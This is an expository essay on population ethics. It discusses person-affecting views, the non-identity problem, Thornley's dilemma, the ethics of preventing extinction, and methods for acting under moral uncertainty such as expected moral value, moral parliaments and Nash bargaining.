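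Let *x* be the option in which Adam exists alone at 10, and *y* the option in which Adam, Eve and Cain all exist at 9. Adam's loss in *y* gives a reason of strength 1 to choose *x*, and the good lives of Eve and Cain contribute –18. On the soft theory, 1 offset by –18 is zero, so both options are permissible. On the hard theory, good lives can offset only the badness of other new lives. Nobody has a bad life here, so the result is 1 and we must choose *x*. Both theories permit us to create three people at 10, 10 and –1, because –1 offset by 20 is zero.

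Even a soft theory permits us to make Adam worse off by creating Eve and Cain only if total welfare does not fall. If creating them would reduce his welfare from 10 to –10, their combined welfare of 18 would offset only part of his loss of 20, leaving a reason of strength 2 against creating them.

Many theorists prefer hard views. Roberts holds that we ought to feed a starving child rather than create a happy one, whereas a soft view may permit either. Thomas wonders whether this judgement depends on our power over the starving child, which is not a matter of welfare. He also finds it puzzling that good new lives could justify creating bad ones but could never justify a small loss to someone who exists anyway. The coin example raises another doubt about hard views. If we must leave Adam alone at 10, the three principles imply that we must give a possible person an even chance of a life at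 10 rather than a certain life at 9. Roberts thinks that either is permissible in such a case, and it is hard to see whom the certain life at 9 would wrong.

Thomas suggests that the value of outcomes may track total welfare even if we are not always required to produce the most valuable outcome. Extinction could then be an enormous loss, as the total view implies, but we might have no obligation to prevent it.

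### The non-identity problem

The cases so far involve adding extra people, but many choices instead change which people will exist. A couple who wait a year before conceiving, for example, will have a different child. Suppose we can create one person at level 1 or a different person at level 10. The worse-off person has no complaint if we create her, since she has a good life and could not otherwise have existed. Yet choosing the worse life for no reason still seems wrong to many people. This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous.

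A narrow view permits either choice. On Thomas's narrow formulas, nobody is necessary and nobody has a bad life, so there is no reason that the difference of 9 could strengthen or offset. A wide view requires us to create the better-off person. Thomas does not think the answer is obvious and cites David Boonin's counterexamples to the wide view. If the life at level 1 belonged to a contented horse, creating it instead of a happier human would not seem objectionable.

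Thomas's wide theories pair off the contingent people statistically. Suppose one option would create three people with an average welfare of 10, and the other would create two different people with an average of 4. We compare two lives at 10 with two lives at 4, as if the same two people existed either way, and count the third life as excess. On the wide, hard theory, excess lives matter only if they are bad on average. On the wide, soft theory, good excess lives can also offset reasons to choose the other option.

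### Cycles

Comparing options two at a time can lead in a circle. Thomas uses a version of an old puzzle:

| | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | – | – |
| Q | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| S | 95 | 125 | 125 |

On the narrow, hard theory, we ought to choose Q over P, because Adam gains 5. We ought to choose S over Q, because the same people exist in both and their total rises by 30. But we ought to choose P over S, because Adam gains 5 and we have no duty to create the others. So when all three options are available, each is worse than one of the others by the theory's standard.

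Elections can produce similar cycles, in which a majority prefers each candidate to the next and the last to the first. Thomas therefore borrows Markus Schulze's beatpath voting rule. The strength of a chain of reasons is that of its weakest link. The rule excludes an option if a chain from it to another option is stronger than every chain leading back. The chain from Q to S has strength 30, while the only chain back, through P, has strength 5, so Q is impermissible. The chains between P and S have strength 5 in both directions, so we may choose either.

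A more lenient rule might permit every option in the circle. It would then also have to permit a fourth option, in which Adam lives alone at 96, because this option beats S and so belongs to the circle. But this option is P with a needless loss to Adam, and Beatpath excludes it.

Soft theories avoid circles because they never require choosing one option over another unless it has the higher expected total welfare. The version Thomas published in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in 2022 develops two theories instead of four, and the two differ over the non-identity problem. It also adds new arguments that creating good lives can justify doing harm, but leaves out the working paper's extra material on hard views and cyclic choice.

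### Preventing extinction or improving the future

The working paper ends by applying all four theories to extinction. Thomas imagines three possible futures. A great future contains perhaps 10^20 lives, all well worth living. A drab future contains just as many people, whose lives are on average barely worth living. An extinct future contains nobody. There are three options:

- A: keep the status quo, which will probably lead to a great future but carries equal small risks of a drab future and of extinction.
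- B: remove the risk of extinction, so that a great future takes the place of the extinct one, while present people bear some cost.
- C: remove the risk of a drab future, so that a great future takes its place, while present people bear the same cost as in B.

| Theory | A or B | A or C | B or C | All three available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, soft | either | C | either | B or C |
| Wide, soft | either | C | either | B or C |
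| Narrow, hard | A | C | either | C |
| Wide, hard | A | C | C | C |

All four theories rule out A, the status quo, but only because C, improving the drab future, is available. If C were not an option, both soft theories would permit us to leave the risk of extinction as it is, and both hard theories would require us to. None of the four requires B, preventing extinction. The good lives that B would make possible can at most justify choosing it despite its downsides.

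Thomas's results depend heavily on his assumptions. He supposes that B and C have equal expected total welfare, higher than that of A, and that the drab future and the great future that replaces it would have no people in common. He also supposes that the drab future contains many bad lives alongside the good ones, and that their expected badness exceeds the loss to present people. This is easy to imagine, because even a tiny proportion of 10^20 lives vastly outnumbers the present population. The narrow theories favour C over A only if this last assumption holds. If C makes present people worse off by 5 units and prevents bad lives with an expected total of –20, there is a reason of strength 15 to choose C over A. If the bad lives total only –2, there is a reason of strength 3 to choose A instead. The soft theory lets the great future's good lives cancel this reason and permits either option,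 while the hard theory requires A. The wide theories favour C even without the bad lives, because A and C lead to the same expected number of people and average welfare is higher in C.

The narrow, hard verdict also depends on how offsetting works. Thomas subtracts the good lives in one option from those in the other, then uses the difference to offset bad lives. Alternatively, the good lives in each option could offset the bad lives in that same option. The drab future's good lives would then offset its bad ones, there would be nothing to gain from C, and the theory would require A. Thomas tentatively rejects this version because of a case in which we can create either two people, at 5 and –1, or a third person at 5. The alternative rule permits creating the pair, which he thinks is wrong. This one case is weak support for a choice that makes such a large difference to what we should do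 about the future.

In his talk, Thomas drew the more modest practical lesson that many versions of the Asymmetry support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives, even if this makes present people somewhat worse off.

The assumption that B leaves present people worse off on balance matters at least as much. Lewis's count of present lives suggests that preventing extinction could instead benefit them on balance. The term for necessary people would then favour B over A, and if the future were great and contained no bad lives, nothing would count against B. All four theories would therefore require B when A is the only alternative.

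The narrow, soft theory has an odd implication when the future would contain some bad lives, as it realistically would. Suppose B benefits present people by 5 and leads to bad lives with an expected total of –8 and good lives with an expected total of 100. The soft formula adds 5 and –8 to get –3, which the good lives then offset to zero, so we may let the risk stand. On the narrow, hard formula, the good lives first cancel the bad ones, leaving the benefit of 5, so we must choose B. The soft theory more readily permits losses to present people for the sake of new lives, yet here only the hard theory requires us to reduce the risk.

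### Thornley's dilemma

In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024), Elliott Thornley argues that no theory of this kind can be right. He argues against every view on which we are permitted but not required to create people with good lives, other things equal, and raises different problems for narrow and wide views. He sets out the cases in a shorter account posted under his initials, *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (EJT 2024).

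Suppose we can create Amy at welfare level 1 or Bobby at welfare level 100. A narrow view permits either. Now add the option of creating both at 10. If we may still create Amy at 1, we may choose an option that is worse for her than creating both and has no compensating advantage. If we may create both, we may reduce Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 to add a mediocre life. If we may only create Bobby at 100, then adding an option we are forbidden to choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone. Thornley compares this last result to a diner who orders apple pie instead of blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry.

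Thomas's narrow theories give the last of these answers. Creating both beats creating Amy alone, because Amy gains 9. Creating Bobby alone beats creating both, because Bobby gains 90, and Amy's 10 can offset only a little of this on the soft theory and none on the hard one. Under Beatpath, creating Bobby alone is therefore the only permissible option. MichaelStJules, commenting on the post, replied that the diner seems strange because we can think of no reason for the switch, whereas a narrow view gives one. This reply is persuasive, because once Amy could have had 10, she has a complaint about being created at 1 that she did not have before.

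Wide views avoid this problem because they require us to create Bobby from the start, but they have trouble with choices made one after another. Suppose pulling the left lever creates Amy at welfare level 1, and pulling the right lever prevents Bobby from being created at 100. Each choice seems permissible on its own, since we may create Amy and need not create Bobby. But if someone ties the levers together, so that we must pull both or neither, we are choosing between Amy and Bobby, and a wide view forbids pulling both. It seems odd that tying the levers together should change what we may do. To avoid this, a wide view could forbid us to pull the right lever once we have pulled the left. Then what we may do depends on what we did in the past, perhaps decades ago. A friend who once declined to have a very happy child might now be forbidden to have a slightly less happy one, however wonderful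 that child's life would be.

MichaelStJules answers that what we may do depends on which outcomes are still available. Before we touch either lever, we could still bring about Bobby alone, so it is wrong to plan to end up with Amy alone. Once we have irreversibly created Amy, Bobby alone is no longer possible, and we may decline to create him. Thornley objects that the string then still makes a difference, and asks why we should commit in advance to creating Bobby if existing is no better for him than not existing. MichaelStJules's answer seems coherent, but Thomas's theories don't supply it, because he sets sequential choice aside. This omission matters because decisions about future generations are made one after another.

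In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley separately argues that, given cases in which one person splits into two, person-affecting views must either have problems closely analogous to their rivals' or stop being truly person-affecting.

Thornley thinks it plausible that the non-identity dilemma gives us reason to do more to prevent extinction, but that conclusion needs much more argument. If the dilemma succeeds, we are required to create good lives when all else is equal. In Thomas's case, all else is not equal, because B is worse for present people. How much they must give up depends on how strong the requirement is, which the dilemma does not determine.

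## Acting when unsure whether neutrality is true

Every theory of population ethics has implications that are hard to accept, and impossibility theorems show that a theory can avoid some of them only by having others. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, conclude that any honest inquirer should be uncertain which theory is right. But we have to make decisions that affect the risk of extinction before philosophers agree, so we need a way to choose while unsure.

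Greaves and Ord favour ranking options by expected moral value. An option's expected moral value is the sum of its values according to each moral theory, each multiplied by our credence in that theory. We already treat ordinary uncertainty this way. A cyclist locks her bike even if the chance of theft that day is below 5 per cent, because losing the bike would be far worse than having to lock it. Similarly, a theory we think unlikely can determine what we should do if it implies that much more is at stake than other theories do.

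### Comparing stakes between theories

To average over theories, we have to measure their values on a common scale. Suppose one population has 4 people with a wellbeing of 50 each, and another has 16 people with a wellbeing of 25 each. On the total view, their values are 200 and 400. On the average view, which ranks populations by average wellbeing, their values are 50 and 25. If we give each view half our credence, the larger population comes out ahead by ½ × 200 − ½ × 25 = 87.5. But the average view doesn't fix the size of its units. Multiplying its values by a million preserves all its comparisons, but the smaller population then comes out ahead.

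For the total view and the presentist view there is a natural solution, which Greaves and Ord call content-based. The two views disagree only about whether future people count, so we can suppose that a unit of welfare for a living person has the same value on both. Giving a benefit to each of ten future people is then worth ten times as much on the total view as giving it to one living person, and worth nothing on the presentist view.

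An illustrative example with made-up numbers shows what follows. A policy would give present people benefits worth 10^9 lives, after subtracting any expected deaths among them, but would add a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction. There are 10^16 good future lives at stake. On the presentist view, the policy is worth 10^9. On the total view it also costs 10^16 × 10^-3 = 10^13 expected lives, ten thousand times the benefit. If *p* is our credence in the total view and the rest of our credence is in the presentist view, the policy's expected moral value is

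10^9 − *p* × 10^13,

which is negative whenever *p* is above 1 in 10,000. Even someone who is 99.9 per cent sure that only present people matter should reject the policy.

### Why large numbers favour the total view

Greaves and Ord prove that this pattern is general. In their extinction scenario, a safe option leaves present people as they are, and a risky option makes them slightly better off but adds a small chance that there will be no later generations. As the number of possible future people grows, the safe option's advantage on the total view increases without limit. The risky option's advantage on the presentist view stays the same, since it depends only on present people. The average view might favour either option, but only by a limited amount, because adding people at a given level of welfare cannot push the average past that level. So if we have any credence in the total view,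 the safe option eventually has the higher expected moral value. This holds for any exchange rate between the theories that does not change with the size of the population.

The view that prevails may be a critical-level view, which measures each life's value from a neutral, or critical, level, as Broome's theory does. The total view is the special case in which this level is zero. Credences in several such views together have the same effect as credence in a single one. For example, 40 per cent credence in the total view and 10 per cent in a view with a critical level of 10 are equivalent to 50 per cent in a view with a critical level of 2. If future lives had a welfare of only 1, each would count as a loss, and a large enough number of them would make extinction preferable.

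To estimate whether real populations are large enough, Greaves and Ord assume that humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion people in each century, which makes 7 × 10^13 future lives. In their model, present people could lower the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if each gave up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime wellbeing. The sacrifice is equivalent to 7 million lives and the expected gain is 700 million, so the total view favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it. A credence in the total view of about 1 per cent of our credence in person-affecting views is therefore enough to favour the sacrifice. The model leaves out deaths among present people, but these would add at most 70,000 expected lives, which is 1 per cent of the sacrifice. For a project to settle 100,000 planets, Greaves and Ord estimate that the total view's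 preference is a hundred million times as strong as the person-affecting view's.

These estimates depend on the content-based comparison. We could instead rescale the theories so that the gap between the best and worst options is equal on each. If we do this for the two options in our example, the number of future lives (10^16) no longer affects the result, and we should adopt the policy unless our credence in the total view exceeds one half. Rules that rescale over a wider set of options give less predictable results, and Greaves and Ord say that on this approach "all bets are off".

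### Theories that resist

The proof covers only theories that rank every pair of outcomes without cycles and assign numbers to the differences between them. This excludes the most defensible form of neutrality, which holds that adding good lives can make two worlds incomparable. Greaves and Ord instead discuss presentist and similar views, and admit that they have very little idea how to handle the fully general case.

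The omission could be decisive. Rabinowicz permits a range of thresholds for welcoming a new life, and each works like a critical level, so we can try combining it with the total view in the way just described. Suppose that all thresholds from 0 to 100 are permissible, that future lives would have a welfare of 50, and that we have 1 per cent credence in the total view. The combined thresholds then run from 0 to 99. Lives at 50 are still within this range, so survival and extinction remain incomparable however many lives are at stake. This is only one way to extend the method, but it suggests that a credence in the total view large enough to overwhelm presentism might barely affect neutrality.

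Views that give extra weight to suffering are a problem even within the limits of the proof. Greaves and Ord doubted that any serious theory would favour the risky option more and more strongly, without limit, as the threatened population grew. Rozendal's (2019) master's thesis, *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, describes a family of views that can do this. On these views good lives have value, but bad lives count for more, say ten times as much. Suppose the good lives in a future have a total welfare of 10^24 and the bad lives −0.5 × 10^24. That future is worth 0.5 × 10^24 on the total view, but −0.4 × 10^24 if good welfare has a tenth of the weight of bad, in which case extinction would be better. The two views disagree whenever a future contains more good welfare than bad, but less than ten times as much.

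Here we cannot work out how to compare the theories from their content alone. Both may give bad lives the same weight, with the second giving good lives a tenth of the usual weight. Or both may give good lives the same weight, with the second treating bad lives as ten times worse. With equal credence in both views, the future has an expected moral value of 0.05 × 10^24 on the first interpretation and −1.75 × 10^24 on the second, so even the sign depends on which interpretation we choose.

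Rozendal sets aside views that give good lives no weight, because they always favour extinction and seem implausible. But someone who thinks that bad new lives are bad and good ones merely neutral might well hold such a view. If this view agrees with the total view about bad lives, the future has positive expected moral value only when our credence in the total view exceeds the ratio of bad welfare to good. In Rozendal's case this ratio is one half, so a credence of 1 per cent would be far too low.

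### Fanaticism

Another objection is that the method is fanatical, meaning it lets tiny probabilities of enormous value determine our choices. In the thought experiment Pascal's Mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises any amount of value you name in return. However little you believe him, a large enough promise makes handing over the wallet the better bet. A moral theory we barely believe could determine our choices in the same way if its stakes were high enough.

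Greaves and Ord agree that you should keep your wallet. But they think the extinction scenario is more like home insurance, which is sensible even if the chance of making a claim is well under 1 per cent. Given the state of the debate, they say, nobody's credence in the total view and its critical-level relatives should be much below 1 per cent, and there is nothing repugnant about recommending that we avoid extinction. This is a good answer for the policy in our example, where the added risk is one in a thousand. It is weaker when the empirical probability is also tiny, because the two probabilities multiply. If a project lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion and our credence in the total view is 1 per cent, the chance that it achieves something of astronomical value is 1 in 10^11, which looks much more like the mugger's offer.

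Maximising expected moral value also leads to a version of what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, for any population of very happy people, there is a better one with far more people whose lives are barely worth living. Under this method, even the slightest credence in the total view commits us to choosing such a population, although its members' welfare must be slightly above our combined critical level rather than slightly above zero. Greaves and Ord reply that the difference in stakes explains how choosing it could be right even if the total view is false. Yet they accept that this case may be much closer to Pascal's Mugging, and that it is more plausible to count it against the method. They think it calls for a limited change in how we treat extreme cases, but say that rejecting the method altogether would not be unreasonable.

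In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) doubts that such a repair is available. We could put a ceiling on value, but the total view has no ceiling, and a version with one is a different theory that we could also be unsure about. We could instead be averse to moral risk and give less and less weight to additional value. But then large differences disappear near the top of the scale. If 100,000 units are at stake on one theory and 10,000 on another, both can end up so close to the maximum that 51 per cent credence in the second outweighs 49 per cent in the first. Rescaling theories to give them equal influence has a similar drawback, since it treats a theory on which a choice is trivial like one on which it is very important.

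Baker also discusses amplified theories, which give the same rankings and explanations as the originals but make everything matter more. They also threaten the total view's dominance. Suppose we have 1 per cent credence in the total view and one-in-a-thousand credence in a presentist view on which everything matters 10^9 times as much as usual. The policy now gains 10^15 from the amplified view and loses only 10^11 from the total view, so we should adopt it after all. Greaves and Ord would give such "hysterical" theories very little credence, and a strict content-based comparison does not allow for them. Baker thinks we have little except raw intuition for choosing between a theory and its amplifications. This makes the total view's dominance less secure than the arithmetic suggests.

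### Favourite theories, parliaments and bargains

Other methods give different verdicts on the same policy. Suppose our credence is 90 per cent in the presentist view and 10 per cent in the total view, so that expected moral value clearly favours rejecting the policy.

The simplest alternative is to follow our favourite theory, the one in which we have the most credence, and adopt the policy. This ignores the stakes. It also depends on how we count theories. If we split the presentist view into ten variants, each with a credence of 9 per cent, the total view becomes our favourite at 10 per cent and we would reject the policy, although our opinions about future people have not changed.

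Nick Bostrom and others have suggested imagining a moral parliament. In the version Baker describes, each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates debate and bargain over what to do. On a simple vote, the presentist majority would pass the policy. But the delegates for the total view care enormously about extinction, so they might offer their support on other matters in exchange for blocking the policy. Lewis points out that, if his estimate is right, person-affecting delegates would consider reducing the risk of extinction good, though not the best use of resources. This makes reducing the risk look more valuable, however many seats they hold. In our example, they would still want something in return for blocking the policy, because it benefits present people on balance.

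Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make the bargaining precise by using a solution that the mathematician John Nash devised for negotiations between people. It starts from a disagreement point, the outcome if the parties fail to reach a deal. For each option, we take each theory's gain over that point, raise it to the power of our credence in the theory, and multiply the results. The option with the largest product wins, and lotteries count as options. Suppose the disagreement point gives each theory its worst available result. If *q* is the probability of adopting the policy, we maximise

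*q*^0.9 × (1 − *q*)^0.1,

which is greatest when *q* is 0.9. We should therefore hold a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of adopting the policy. Raising the number of future lives to 10^30 would change nothing, because multiplying all of a theory's values by a constant does not affect which option wins. This largely protects us from fanaticism, although Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that some other disagreement points can still let a low-credence theory prevail.

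A lottery is an odd way to decide whether to risk extinction, but a good compromise would sometimes make it unnecessary. Suppose a modified policy kept 70 per cent of the benefit and removed 70 per cent of the added risk. If our credence in each view were between 30 and 70 per cent, the outcome of the bargain would be the modified policy, with no lottery.

The outcome also depends on which decisions we make together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to preventing extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, on which the killing matters far more. If she treats the choices separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she treats them as one choice, she should refuse to kill and give the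 money to preventing extinction, since this follows each theory on the choice that matters more under it. With the numbers in their example, a credence of just over 5 per cent in total utilitarianism would be enough for this result. Bargaining over many decisions together can therefore make an unlikely theory decisive about extinction, without any comparison of stakes between theories.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the choice between one large decision and several small ones is arbitrary. In 2019 they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to maximising expected value. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), is more favourable to bargaining, finding it neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

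In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) defend a version modelled on a market. Each theory's representative receives a share of our resources equal to our credence in the theory, and may spend it or trade. Suppose Jane is evenly split between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is wrong. Without a deal, half of her money would pay for fertility treatment and half for contraception, and the two would cancel out. Both representatives would do better by agreeing to spend everything on bed nets against malaria. If Jane instead had the credences in our example, and the total view's representative wanted to prevent extinction, a tenth of her money would go to that unless the representatives found a better deal.

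We cannot split the policy itself in this way. Kaczmarek and colleagues offer two rules for such cases. We could hold a lottery with chances equal to our credences, or skip the lottery and choose the option most likely to win it. Here the second rule leads us to adopt the policy, as following our favourite theory does.

One proposed solution to the problem about Jenny is that she should consider every plan she can decide on now. She can easily make both choices at once, so she should refuse to kill and give the money to preventing extinction. For a government considering the risky policy, though, this means the right choice depends on what else it can decide at the same time.
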